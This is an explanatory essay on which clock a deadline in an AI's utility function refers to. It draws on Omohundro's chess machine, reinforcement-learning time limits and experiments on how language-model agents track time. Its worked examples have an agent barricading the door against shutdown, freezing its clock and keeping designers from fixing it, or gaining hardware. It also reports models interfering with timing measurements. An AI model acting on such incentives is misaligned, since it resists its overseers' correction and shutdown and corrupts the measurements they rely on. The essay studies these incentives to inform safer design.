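# What the time in a time-bounded utility function refers to

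## What a deadline in a utility function says, and what it leaves open

A time-bounded utility function assigns value only to what happens within a fixed span of time. In economics and AI theory, a utility function is the standard way to write down what an agent is trying to achieve. Theorists who study advanced AI often use utility functions with no end date, which give an agent a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually get more of what it values later. A deadline could remove that reason, since an agent that values nothing after Friday has nothing to gain by still running on Saturday. But "time" can mean the time on ordinary clocks, the number of steps the agent's program has run, the time in one frame of reference among many, or the time inside a simulation, and Friday may be over in some of these senses but not in others.

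### A chess machine with one year to run

In *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, a talk to the World Transhumanist Association, Steve Omohundro (2008) asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that the robot would resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess when it is off, and that it would break into other computers if that got it more processing power. He then tried to design a clever machine that could do no harm, an exercise he had expected to be trivial. The machine would run only on particular hardware for one year, play the reigning world champion at the end of the year, and turn itself off. Leaving its hardware, or still running after the year, would count for the machine as a terrible outcome.

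Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, found a flaw in it, which Omohundro passed on in the talk. Just before the machine turns itself off, it can't be certain that its model of the world is right. The opponent may have been an impostor, the match may have taken place in a simulation, or space-time may differ from the machine's model and "it has not been a year". If any of these is true, turning off now would be a very serious mistake, so the machine investigates instead. Omohundro saw no natural end to the investigation and thought that the machine might use up all the resources in the universe on it.

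The impostor and the simulated match raise doubts about whether the machine has done its job. The doubt about the year concerns the clause that Omohundro added to make the machine harmless. On his description, the machine loses a great deal by running past its year, so one might expect it to stop early if it is unsure whether the year is over. Whether it does depends on how much it would lose by stopping too early or running too late, and on the probability it assigns to the year being over, and Omohundro gave no figures for either.

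Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, a direct reply to the talk, calls the analysis sloppy. He argues that a properly built agent would want good evidence before taking such doubts seriously, and that in any case the designers can set the utility of being off equal, at every moment, to what the agent expects from staying on. These points weaken the claim that any small doubt is enough, but they don't settle what a year is. If being off were worth as much as being on from the first day, the agent would have no reason to prefer a year of study to switching off at once. So the designers want its preference to shift toward being off at the end of the year, and they still have to decide which year they mean.

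### Utility, expected utility and credence

Omohundro and Tyler both have in mind an expected-utility maximiser, an idealised agent whose preferences are separate from its beliefs. Its utility function represents its preferences by giving every way things could turn out a number, higher for better. Its beliefs are credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action would lead to that result.

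Suppose a laundry-folding robot gets one unit of utility for each shirt it folds. A fast method folds ten shirts four times out of five, and otherwise jams and folds none, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A slow method always folds seven. An expected-utility maximiser uses the fast one. Omohundro expects advanced machines to maximise expected utility because of a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern began in the 1940s and others extended. According to the theorem, an agent that behaves in any other way leaves itself open to exploitation. His example is someone who prefers Palo Alto to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to Palo Alto, and so drives in circles burning fuel.

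Credences about matters of fact almost never reach 1, and this causes trouble for goals that look limited. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of the broomstick from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, ordered to fill a cauldron before 1pm. The broomstick gets the maximum utility of 1 once the cauldron is at least 90% full. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's credence that it is full stays slightly below 1, because its cameras could be faulty or its memory corrupted. Another bucket raises that credence slightly, and the utility function doesn't penalize extra buckets, so the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

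The broomstick could add all of those surplus buckets before 1pm, so the example does not show that a deadline fails once it has passed. However, the broomstick will also never be fully certain that 1pm has come, and Shulman's question about the year relies on this uncertainty.

### Where the deadline sits

Computer scientists had a formal definition of a deadline well before Omohundro's talk. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian needed one to prove which programs do best when computing an answer takes time. They treat time as a series of instants numbered with the whole numbers from 0 upwards. At each instant the agent receives an observation and takes an action, which may be a null action if it is still computing. The utility function scores the whole resulting sequence of world states. Their running example is a mail-sorting machine that has to read the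 address on each envelope and send the envelope to a bin before the next one arrives.

Sending the envelope to a bin is a final action: it ends the episode. A task has a fixed deadline at time t_d if two conditions hold:

- a given final action brings the same utility whenever the agent takes it, so long as that is no later than t_d;
- actions after t_d have no effect on utility.

The formal version of the second condition requires that if one course of action ranks no better than another at t_d, it ranks no better at any later time. Two courses of action that are the same up to t_d and differ only afterwards must therefore rank equally.

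Russell and Subramanian argue that deadlines are mainly constraints on the utility function, rather than part of the description of the environment, where the envelopes and bins belong. They compare a deadline with its opposite, the starter's pistol. A sprinter has to move after the pistol to avoid a false start, whereas someone with a deadline has to act before it. The pistol and the deadline could fall at the same moment on the same clock, and the difference would lie in how utility depends on acting before or after that moment.

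An agent can't work out which clock a deadline in its utility function refers to just by inspecting clocks, because nothing on any of them marks it as the right one. If the deadline were instead an event in the world, such as a door closing, an agent that was unsure about it could go and look. Russell and Subramanian didn't need to draw this distinction, because their agents live on a single sequence of instants, so there is only one clock that the deadline could refer to.

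For an agent that works for reward step by step, a time-bounded utility function can be written as a pair (τ, R). Here τ, the Greek letter tau, is a natural number, and R is a family of reward functions, one for each step t from 0 to τ − 1. Each reward function R_t takes the state s_t of the world and the agent's action a_t at that step and returns a number. An agent that starts at step 0 gets the sum

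U = R_0(s_0, a_0) + R_1(s_1, a_1) + … + R_(τ−1)(s_(τ−1), a_(τ−1))

and nothing afterwards. The more usual formula in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has no last term. It goes on for ever and shrinks each later reward by a constant factor.

The number τ has no unit. Suppose the designers of the laundry robot want it to work for ten minutes, and set τ = 600 because it completes one cycle of observing and acting each second. If the same program runs on a processor that manages ten cycles a second, the sum ends after one minute. At one cycle every ten seconds, it ends after an hour and forty minutes. The formula is the same in each case, but the length of a cycle, which increases t by one, differs. This hardly matters in a toy problem. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a small grid with two goals, a penalty for each move and a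 limit of three steps. An agent there that takes account of the remaining time learns to stay put when it can no longer reach a goal. Steps are the only time in that grid, but the laundry robot also operates in clock time.

### What happens when time runs out

Both of these definitions describe a flat deadline, after which nothing the agent does changes its utility. Such a deadline gives the agent no reason to stop. If the laundry robot is certain at minute eleven that its ten minutes are over, then switching off, folding another towel and setting fire to the ironing board all have the same expected utility, so an expected utility maximiser could do any of them. Arbital notes the same about the broomstick, which could destroy the world after 1pm without losing any utility. If the robot has even the slightest credence that some of the ten minutes remain, folding the towel has the highest expected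 utility.

A deadline also creates a problem before it arrives. Tyler points out that an agent that values nothing after the year 2100 will not be properly concerned about the effects of its waste after that year. It will probably push a problem past that date if it can gain by doing so. He compares this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection delays the harmful effects of genes until late in life. In its ninth minute, the laundry robot would leave a hot iron face down on a shirt if moving the iron meant one fewer towel and the fire would not start until minute eleven.

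Under a penalised deadline, the agent loses utility if it is still running when the time is up, so it has a reason to switch off. Omohundro's chess machine has such a deadline. So does a later proposal, the shutdown timer, whose penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the agent could have gained by staying on. But the agent now has utility at stake after the deadline, and the designers have to define what counts as still running. Tyler thinks this is difficult because a machine can build other machines or subcontract its work, and switching off the original would not stop them from continuing its task.

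The two kinds of deadline also differ in which mistakes about the time lower the robot's utility. Under a flat deadline, only stopping too early does, because the robot folds fewer towels than it could have. With a penalty for lateness, stopping too late lowers it as well.

A deadline of either kind has to stay fixed. Suppose one robot values what happens in the ten minutes after it starts, and another values, at every moment, the next ten minutes. Four minutes in, the first has six minutes left to care about, while the second still has ten, because its horizon has moved from minute ten to minute fourteen. The second robot will never reach a time when it has nothing to gain, so a moving horizon, however short, does not give it a reason to accept being switched off. An instruction such as "care about the next five seconds" could describe either kind of agent, depending on whether the five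 seconds are counted once, from the start, or again from each step.

A moving horizon also makes the agent's earlier and later preferences conflict. Suppose the robot's battery holds enough charge for ten minutes of fast folding. At the start, the robot is willing to drain the battery by minute ten, since minute eleven is worth nothing to it. At minute five, it values everything up to minute fifteen and would prefer to have gone slower. The robot could foresee this change at the start and would have a reason to prevent it, for instance by locking its motors at full speed. A robot with a fixed deadline has no such conflict, because minute eleven never counts. In reinforcement learning, "fixed horizon" can also mean a fixed number of steps ahead of the current one, which is a moving horizon.

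### Ten minutes on which clock

A reading of the deadline specifies which clock the deadline refers to. Suppose the laundry robot starts at 14:00, has a fixed deadline ten minutes later, and normally goes through one cycle a second.

The designers most likely have wall-clock time in mind, the physical time kept by ordinary clocks on Earth, which puts the deadline at 14:10. The program, if they wrote it in the (τ, R) form, probably uses the step count, which is the number of cycles of observation and action the robot has gone through. The deadline then falls after 600 cycles, which is also 14:10 if the robot runs normally. But if a technician suspends the robot's computer from 14:03 to 14:08, the counter stops too, and the 600th cycle comes at 14:15.

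According to relativity, two accurate clocks that start together and travel differently can show different elapsed times when they meet again. So "ten minutes" might also mean ten minutes of proper time, which a clock carried by the robot would show, or ten minutes of coordinate time, which one chosen reference frame assigns to events everywhere. The difference is negligible for a robot in a laundry room, but it is larger for a machine that travels at a large fraction of the speed of light.

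Finally, the laundry room might be a simulation. Simulated time then passes inside the room, while host time passes in the world containing the computer that runs it. If the simulation runs at a sixtieth of host speed, ten simulated minutes take ten hours of host time. Designers who test their robots in simulation before building them have a practical reason to know which of the two they meant.

For most machines on most days these readings agree to within a fraction of a second, which is presumably why people write "ten minutes" without specifying further. Call a reading open if its deadline has not yet passed, and closed if it has. When the readings disagree, some can be open while others are closed. In the case of the suspended computer, the wall-clock deadline has passed by 14:12, but the robot has run only 420 cycles, so the wall-clock reading is closed while the step-count reading is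 open, with 180 cycles to go.

The robot could be unsure whether to stop at 14:12 for two different reasons. One is clock uncertainty, which is doubt about what a known clock now shows or ought to show. For example, the robot might know that the deadline is 14:10 by the wall clock but suspect that the wall clock is fast. The other is referent uncertainty, where the robot might know both the correct time and its own cycle count but not which of them the deadline in its utility function refers to.

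Clock uncertainty is an ordinary kind of ignorance. An agent has only evidence about the time, but the same holds for anything else it might value. An athlete who wants to win a medal also has only evidence that she has won one. The robot can check its clock against a second clock or a radio signal, which will raise its credence that 14:10 has passed towards 1, though never all the way. Russell and Subramanian cover a closely related case, which they call a stochastic deadline. Their agent does not know when the deadline falls, but has a probability for each instant at which it might. It calculates the utility of a course of action by averaging the utilities under each possible deadline, weighted by those probabilities. In some versions, the agent receives a special observation, called a herald, when the deadline arrives. All the possible deadlines are still instants on the same timeline.

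With referent uncertainty there is no such line, and a second clock doesn't help a robot that already knows what every clock shows. Information about its own utility function would help, as would information about what its designers intended, if its utility function gives weight to that. Shulman's question about space-time can be read as being about either kind of uncertainty. The chess machine might think there is a plain fact about how long it has been running and that its model of physics has led it to measure this wrongly. Or it might have discovered that "how long it has been running" has several correct answers.

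Referent uncertainty does not seem to arise for a simple program, because its utility function is a mathematical function and the program maximises whichever one it has. If t is the step counter, the deadline is in steps, even if the designers were thinking of minutes. This argument is less convincing for an agent whose utility function is about the outside world, since that function takes as its input a history of the world as the agent's model describes it. If the model contains a single quantity called time, the deadline applies to that quantity. If the agent later adopts a better model with several such quantities, something else has to determine which of them inherits the deadline, because the old function is defined only on the old histories. Omohundro met the same difficulty in his talk, while considering a repair to the chess machine's utility function. He said that how a machine's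 internal symbols get their meaning was "very murky", and he had no solution to offer.

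## Deadlines in wall-clock time

If the deadline is in wall-clock time, the laundry robot's ten minutes end at 14:10, but the robot can't observe physical time directly. Its program has to receive a reading from a clock and infer from it whether 14:10 has passed.

### From physical time to a belief about the time

A computer's clock usually counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal and adds the total to a starting time. No crystal vibrates at exactly its nominal rate, so the clock drifts. With an error of 20 parts per million, which is ordinary for cheap quartz, it gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. The drift is about a hundredth of a second over the robot's ten minutes, and ten and a half minutes over the year that Omohundro gave his chess machine if nothing corrects the clock.

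Correcting a clock can also cause errors. Many computers compare their clocks with a time server, and a clock that is ahead may jump back and show the same seconds twice. A machine with a flat backup battery may restart with a date from years ago. Programmers can avoid these jumps by using a monotonic timer, which counts elapsed seconds and never goes backwards. However, it doesn't give the date, and on some systems it stops while the computer sleeps.

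Even with a perfect clock, "ten minutes" can mean more than one thing. Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to civil time to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. If the robot starts at 23:55 UTC on a night when they add one at midnight, 00:05 arrives 601 seconds later. "Stop at 00:05" and "stop after 600 seconds" are both wall-clock deadlines, but on that night they are a second apart. If the deadline is in local time and the clocks go back during the run, the difference is an hour.

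The reading then has to reach the program, often as a timestamp, which goes out of date while the program works. If the last timestamp was 14:08 and the robot spends three minutes choosing its next move, the deadline passes without the robot receiving any new information. A timestamp can also be missing or false.

Doubt about whether a deadline has passed can last much longer when the clock may have been set wrong than when it only drifts. Suppose the clock's error is random, with a standard deviation of two seconds. When the clock shows 14:10:00, the robot's credence that the deadline has passed is 50%. Four seconds later it is about 98%, and it soon gets very close to 100%. Now suppose the robot also has a 1% credence that someone set the clock an hour fast. That credence is still 1% when the clock shows 14:20, because a correct clock and one that is an hour fast both reach 14:20. Reading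 the same clock again can't distinguish the two possibilities, though checking an independent clock could. The doubt about the deadline lasts until the clock shows about 15:10, when the deadline has passed even if the clock is an hour fast.

### Thinking while the clock runs

Thinking also uses up the robot's ten minutes. In the simplest version of decision theory, an agent finds the best action instantly. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program built on that ideal would choose the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long.

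Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, deal with this by making utility depend on when the agent acts. They write u(A, H, t) for the utility of taking action A at time t when H is the true state of the world. Their examples come from emergency medicine, where t starts when the emergency does. To get the numbers, they ask a decision maker to compare treatment at time t with an imaginary instant cure that carries a risk of painless death, and to name the risk that would make the two equally good. If that risk is higher for treatment at five minutes than for treatment at one, the difference is the cost of the delay. They then fit a curve to the answers, for example

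u(A, H, t) = u(A, H, t_0) × e^(−kt)

where t_0 is the starting time and a larger k means that the utility falls faster.

Their program, Protos, uses these curves to decide when to stop computing. It calculates the probability of a diagnosis in stages, with upper and lower bounds that close in on the exact answer. Before each new stage, it estimates the expected value of computation, which is the expected utility of acting after one more stage minus the expected utility of acting now. If this value is zero or negative, it stops and recommends the best action based on its current estimate.

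In one of Horvitz and Rutledge's examples, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either heart failure, which is treated with a drug that removes fluid from the body, or a loss of blood volume, which is treated with more fluid. The wrong choice could kill the patient. With k = 0.001 per second for treating heart failure, Protos computes for 115 seconds and recommends treating for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then change the example so that the patient's blood pressure is lower, which raises k to 0.008 per second. Protos now makes the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before its bounds have determined which treatment is better.

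The decay rates explain why treatment is urgent. At the slower rate, treating heart failure after 115 seconds keeps e^(−0.115), or about 89%, of the initial utility. At the faster rate, the same delay would keep only 40%, while treatment after 30 seconds keeps 79%.

However, Horvitz and Rutledge also found cases in which a faster decay in utility made Protos compute for longer. The probability at which one treatment becomes better than the other shifts as the utilities fall, and it can stay between the two bounds as the bounds tighten. Protos also evaluates only one stage ahead, so it can rate several stages in a row as worthwhile while its expected utility keeps falling.

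A bleeding patient's prospects get worse with every second, whereas delay may do no harm until a deadline arrives. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, call the steady loss "urgency" and treat deadlines and uncertain deadlines as separate cost functions. In each case, the expected cost of delaying until time t is the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action at t. They also cover processes whose start time is unknown, as when a patient has been bleeding for an unknown time. Their method averages over the possible durations, much as Russell and Subramanian average over possible deadlines. A robot that knows it has ten minutes but has lost the record of when it started could do the same.

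The laundry robot faces a deadline, but it also loses something with every idle minute, because it could have been folding. Suppose it can fold three shirts a minute straight away, and each minute of planning adds half a shirt a minute to its speed. It can't fold while it plans. If it plans for x minutes, the number of shirts it folds by the deadline is

(3 + 0.5x)(10 − x) = 30 + 2x − 0.5x²

which is highest at x = 2. The robot should plan for two minutes and then fold four shirts a minute for eight minutes, making 32 shirts. It would fold 30 if it didn't plan at all, and 27.5 if it planned for five minutes. After two minutes, a further moment of planning gains nothing overall, so the expected value of computation is zero. With only five minutes before the deadline, the robot should skip planning and start folding.

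### Why the robot gains from speed

If the robot's processor planned twice as fast, each minute of planning would add a whole shirt a minute to its speed. The total would then be (3 + x)(10 − x), which peaks at 42.25 shirts after three and a half minutes of planning. That is more than ten extra shirts, even though the robot's arms are no faster. The robot would also plan for longer, because each minute of planning would achieve more.

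A robot with the slow processor therefore has a reason to get the fast one, even if this takes time. If it spends s minutes fetching and installing the processor, it can then make at most ((13 − s)/2)² shirts. That exceeds 32 if s is below about 1.69 minutes, or 101 seconds. The deadline limits this incentive, since a robot with ten minutes has no use for a data centre that takes a month to build. Omohundro's chess machine had a year, so it could have spent weeks acquiring hardware if he hadn't also required it to keep running on the hardware it started with.

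The robot also has a reason to start at once. If it stands idle for the first two minutes while someone confirms that it has the right laundry, it can fold at most 24.5 shirts in the remaining eight, 7.5 fewer than if it had started immediately. (If it can plan while it waits, it loses nothing, because it would have spent those two minutes planning anyway.) Now suppose that someone might switch the robot off as soon as it starts, and that it could prevent this by spending two minutes barricading the door. It would then fold 24.5 shirts, which is more than the expected number without the barricade if its credence in being switched off is above about 23%. Under a short deadline, such precautions take up a larger share of the robot's time, but it still has a reason to take them.

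Extra processor speed can be worthless in a task with a single final action. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent knows the deadline is at eight seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure, and a faster processor would add nothing. If the deadline is at six seconds, only the first two procedures fit, and doubling the processor's speed raises the value of the best available answer from 0.5 to 0.7.

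If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, the agent can run the procedures in turn and give its best finished answer when the deadline arrives. Russell and Subramanian calculate an expected value of 0.25 for running all three in order of length. At double speed, the same calculation gives 0.435. Every increase in speed helps here because it makes the agent more likely to have a good answer ready in time. So an agent that doesn't know when its time will run out has a reason to be faster, even if a typical deadline would leave it with time to spare.

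### Actual time and displayed time

So far the robot's utility function has referred to the actual time. The clock only measures that time, so setting it back doesn't make 14:10 come any later. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the clock accurate, even when an error would seem to give it more time. If a clock error made it expect twenty minutes instead of ten, it would spend seven minutes planning, the best choice for a twenty-minute run. It would then have only three minutes to fold before the real deadline and would end up with 19.5 shirts instead of 32.

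The robot would therefore also protect its clock from its designers. If they tried to end a run early by moving the clock forward, believing the display would leave the robot with fewer shirts, so it would have a reason to stop them, or to ignore the clock if it knew what they had done.

The designers might instead write a utility function that counts every shirt folded while the clock displays a time before 14:10. The robot can then get more of what it values by setting the clock back. If it freezes the display at 14:09:59, every shirt it folds afterward counts, and it has a reason to keep away anyone who might repair the clock. The same problem arises when a program calculates reward from its own computer's clock, unless its design ties the reward to the actual time.

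According to the proposal for a shutdown timer, an optimal agent would not corrupt its own clock, because doing so would lead it to run past the limit, which would be a large loss under the utility function it has when it decides whether to tamper.

To test the claim, suppose the laundry robot has folded 32 shirts just before the deadline and can then freeze its clock without losing any utility. If it does, it keeps folding four shirts a minute until someone unplugs it at 14:20. Under the penalised deadline, it loses the equivalent of 50 shirts if it is still running after its time is up.

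| Utility refers to | Kind of deadline | Utility with a working clock | Utility with a frozen clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | Flat | 32 | 32 |
| Actual time | Penalised | 32 | −18 |
| Displayed time | Flat | 32 | 72 |
| Displayed time | Penalised | 32 | 72 |

The argument holds only in the second row. It requires a penalised deadline, because under a flat deadline a robot that runs late loses nothing. Such a robot still needs an accurate clock for planning before 14:10, but it has no reason to avoid tampering that takes effect only at the deadline. The argument also requires the penalty to depend on the actual time. If the penalty depends on the displayed time, the robot can avoid it by freezing the clock and keep collecting shirts.

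Designers who have to score an agent by a display can keep the display out of the agent's reach. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents manage their running time, did this by running the timer outside the software container in which each agent worked. The agent could check the time but couldn't see or change the recorded figure. This precaution is sensible even though today's agents are not ideal utility maximisers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that some models had interfered with the timing measurements used to score their work.

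### How language-model agents keep track of time

Nobody writes a time-bounded utility function into a large language model, so experiments on these models can't confirm the incentives above. The experiments do show how well an agent uses a clock reading to form a belief about the time, and whether that belief changes what the agent does.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the text doesn't show how many seconds each token took. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, notes that models have learned how long tasks take people and can read a timestamp if given one, but have no access to their own speed or to how much time has passed while they write. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a fast processor and 20 on a home computer.

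Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was between three and four times too long. The estimates from two smaller open models did not correlate significantly with the actual times. In multi-step tests with tools, GPT-4o reported taking 30 seconds on tasks that had run for ten minutes.

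Newer models estimate elapsed time much better when they can consult a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 how long they had taken on each of 23 finished tasks. With timestamps and other time cues left in the record, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. Without them, it rose to 5.4, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short quiz questions, but all three models were also less accurate without the cues on longer tasks. Their estimates seem to come largely from reading clocks, in which case a false timestamp could mislead them about as easily as it would the laundry robot.

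A model may not use the timestamps it is given. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which the user asks about something the model has already looked up, such as a share price or a regulation. The model has to decide whether to look it up again, and the right decision depends on how long ago it last did so. The researchers compared the models' decisions with human judges' decisions, on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, and with timestamps none scored more than 65%. Most models looked things up more often when they had timestamps, whether or not the judges thought it necessary.

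They also did so more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns as a stand-in for elapsed time. Cheng and colleagues found timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases in the written reasoning of one family of models. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect on the scores, but extra training on such decisions improved them greatly. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time through a hidden channel, separate from the text of the prompt.

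Controlling the length of a run is harder than reporting it. In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work on 222 tasks for set times between one minute and 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. When Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, treated that moment as the start, and answered after 15 minutes.

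In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then sleep until the time was up, so some of its punctuality came from waiting. The researchers also cite a public investigation that described agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, using an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. Both findings show agents trying to learn or manage how long a run lasts, but neither shows that a model values time before a deadline.

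*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested deadlines that had consequences. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, negotiated a job contract with a limit of four, five or six minutes. The software deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it aloud, and the negotiators had no clock. When they were told the limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also gave the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300.

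A lack of information explains only part of this. Repeated warnings that the deadline was approaching, which didn't include the time left, led to even more deals than the countdown. In a later round of tests, Sehgal and colleagues told the negotiators to estimate the remaining time before each move, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest again did better than it did with the countdown. The same instruction slightly reduced the number of deals between copies of GPT-5-mini. The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in only five of the ten model configurations tested, partly because some of the others hardly ever reached a deal under any condition. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, however, reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so it could clearly negotiate.

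## Deadlines counted in the agent's own steps

A wall clock keeps running whatever the robot does. If the deadline is counted in steps, the robot's ten minutes become 600 cycles, and the robot has some control over how long each cycle lasts.

### What counts as a step

In reinforcement learning, the agent and its environment take turns. In each turn, or step, the agent receives an observation and a reward and chooses an action, and the environment then responds with the next observation and reward. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this scheme turn-based because the environment pauses while the agent chooses and the agent pauses until the environment responds.

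AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, uses the same loop. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the agent and the environment as two computers that share two tapes. In cycle k, the agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes an observation and a reward on the other. Cycle k + 1 begins once the agent has read these. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, with more weight on shorter programs. It takes the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from the current cycle to cycle m. Hutter calls m, a number of cycles, the agent's lifetime. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates the formula and still counts the lifetime in cycles.

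The model doesn't specify how many seconds a cycle lasts. Hutter deliberately separated the number of cycles an agent needs from the computing time it needs. One of his examples is a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI needs few cycles to learn to decrypt it because it needs very little information, and the enormous computation required to find the key's prime factors doesn't add to the number of cycles.

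Hutter also describes a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which limits how long each candidate program can run in a cycle. Its computing time per cycle still doubles with each extra bit of allowed program length, which amounts to a factor of about 10^30 at 100 bits. A machine performing 10^18 operations a second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle, even if each program took a single operation.

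### Working back from the last step

An agent with a fixed number of steps can find its best actions by starting from the end. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected sum of rewards from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then chooses as well as possible. With the reward functions R_t and the limit τ from the definition of a time-bounded utility function, the finite-horizon Bellman equation is

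Q_t(s, a) = R_t(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × max_a′ Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Q_τ is zero because nothing counts after the last step. The value of an action depends on t as well as on the state, so the best action in the same state can change as the deadline approaches. In the usual infinite-horizon version, Q has no t, and what is best in a state once is best there always.

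A puzzle from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* shows the difference. An agent starts at A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that costs the agent 1 for every step it spends there. With three steps, numbered 0 to 2, the equation gives these values at A:

| Step | Value of staying | Value of jumping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Jump |
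| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Stay |
| 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Stay |

The agent should stay twice and then jump, so that its time in the trap comes after its last step. The laundry robot leaves a hot iron face down in its ninth minute for the same reason.

An agent that can't tell the steps apart has to follow the same rule each time it is at A. If it always jumps, it gets −1. If it jumps with some fixed probability at each step, it still loses on average, so it does best to stay put and get nothing. Telling it how many steps remain solves the problem.

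The number of steps left also affects how much risk is worth taking. In another puzzle from the same work, a driver is stuck in a queue of cars and gets a reward only for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. Suppose the exit is one place ahead, and a car that neither advances nor crashes stays where it is. With one step left, the driver should overtake, since 80% is better than 50%. With two steps left, the driver should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and again if necessary.

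The paper that presents these puzzles also compares agents trained on 19 simulated movement tasks with and without the remaining time as an input. The input improved results on several tasks and made training more stable. A one-legged robot with 300 steps learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained it distance, and falling over carried no penalty because the run was finished.

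A step limit during training doesn't always give an agent a deadline. Researchers often restart a simulation after a fixed number of steps just to give the agent more varied experience. The agent learns as though nothing after the limit matters if the learning rule treats the final state as worth nothing, but it learns to carry on if the rule adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* reports that a hopping robot trained with such an estimate, in runs of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million.

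Having no last step causes a different problem. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l days of work, and gets a reward only for the holidays. If it has 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it has unlimited days, one more day of work always earns a longer holiday, so it keeps working and never collects any reward.

### How much fits into one step

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a robot in the real world could use clock time in place of steps. The substitution is safe if every step takes the same time. If steps vary in length, a deadline in steps and a deadline in clock time no longer coincide, and an agent that can choose how long its steps last has a reason to adjust them.

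Thinking within a step doesn't bring the deadline any closer. With a wall-clock deadline, the laundry robot did best by planning for two of its ten minutes. Suppose instead that it has 600 one-second cycles and can plan for as long as it likes during the first. After x minutes of planning, it folds about 10 × (3 + 0.5x) shirts. An hour of planning gives 330 shirts and a day gives 7,230. Real planning would stop helping well before that, but until then the deadline gives the robot no reason to stop. It also has no reason to get a faster processor to meet the deadline. It would gain more from actions that achieve more per cycle, such as a single command that starts a whole folding program.

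Waiting also uses few steps, so a small step limit doesn't confine an agent to short-term plans. An instruction to wait until a delivery arrives takes one step, whether the delivery comes in a minute or a month. Even a data centre that takes a month to build is now worth having, because the robot can order it in one cycle, wait for it in the next, and have 598 cycles left in which to use it.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps to fold shirts, one per step, and each step normally takes ten seconds. Its designers would expect it to finish in just under 17 minutes. On step 41, it calls a tool, an outside program whose result it waits for, and the call takes six hours. The wall-clock deadline its designers had in mind passes about ten minutes into the call, but the agent still has 59 steps left when the call ends. It finishes its last step after 6 hours and 16.5 minutes.

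The agent can't act during the call, but it has a reason to prepare for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that someone switches it off. It has a 94% chance of surviving the six hours, and expects to lose about 3.5 of the 59 remaining shirts. If locking the door would remove the risk, the agent should be willing to spend up to three steps on it. If the call lasted 30 days, the agent's chance of surviving would be below 0.1%, and it should be willing to spend 58 of the 59 steps on the lock. So a long call gives the agent a reason to protect itself over a long period, even though the call counts as only one step.

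If the agent starts the tool on its last step, the result comes too late to be worth anything. Under a flat deadline, the agent gains nothing by starting the tool that late, nor by stopping one that is already running.

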